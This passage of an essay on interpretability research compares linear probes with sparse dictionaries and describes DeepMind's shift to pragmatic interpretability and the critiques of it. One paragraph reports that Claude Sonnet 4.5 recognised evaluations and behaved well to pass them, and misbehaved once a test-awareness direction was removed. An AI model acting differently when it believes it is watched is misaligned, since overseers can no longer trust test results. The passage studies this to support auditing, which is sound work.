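Both are partly right. The linear probe is clearly the better choice for blocking harmful requests, but it needs thousands of labelled examples. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where such examples are hard to get. For instance, it would be difficult to collect data that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks the user believes, because their answers are usually the same.

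To reconcile the findings, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries may be less effective for acting on concepts people already know, but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. The toxic persona feature fits this description. The *AuditBench* results are harder to fit, because the agent was looking for unknown behaviour and the dictionary still helped very little.

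### Interpretability judged by its uses

DeepMind's team later changed its aims more broadly. Nanda (2025), whose study took apart the addition network, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team no longer tries to work out complete mechanisms. It chooses a practical problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first.

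*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's essay, gives several reasons. Dictionaries still leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing. Interventions can mislead because other parts of a network may compensate for a disabled one. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 on dictionaries that reconstructed activations more accurately, without finding out how accurate they had to be to be useful.

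The essay's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse dictionaries did no better than this simple method.

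This is the clearest case here of internal evidence changing the result of a real audit. It supports the claim that the zero was misleading. The 8 percent is a less reliable estimate of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, because subtracting a direction could itself cause misbehaviour. The essay calls this kind of side effect a core difficulty. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Developers also learn little from the experiment about why Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in those cases.

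Researchers who want complete mechanisms object that usefulness is a poor guide to basic science. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had worked them out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues more specifically that interpretability methods require more resources than outside tests but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so the work that survives is the work that scores well, which may not help people understand the model.

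The complaint has some force, because hardly anyone needs a network that adds modulo 113, and a team that insisted on practical uses might never have studied how one works. But researchers working on sparse dictionaries spent several years improving a measure without knowing whether it was useful. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and calls it one bet among several. It also accepts understanding as a goal, if someone tests that understanding with a prediction that could fail. One of its examples is finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving its user. A researcher who has correctly identified the cause of the deception should be able to predict which change will work.
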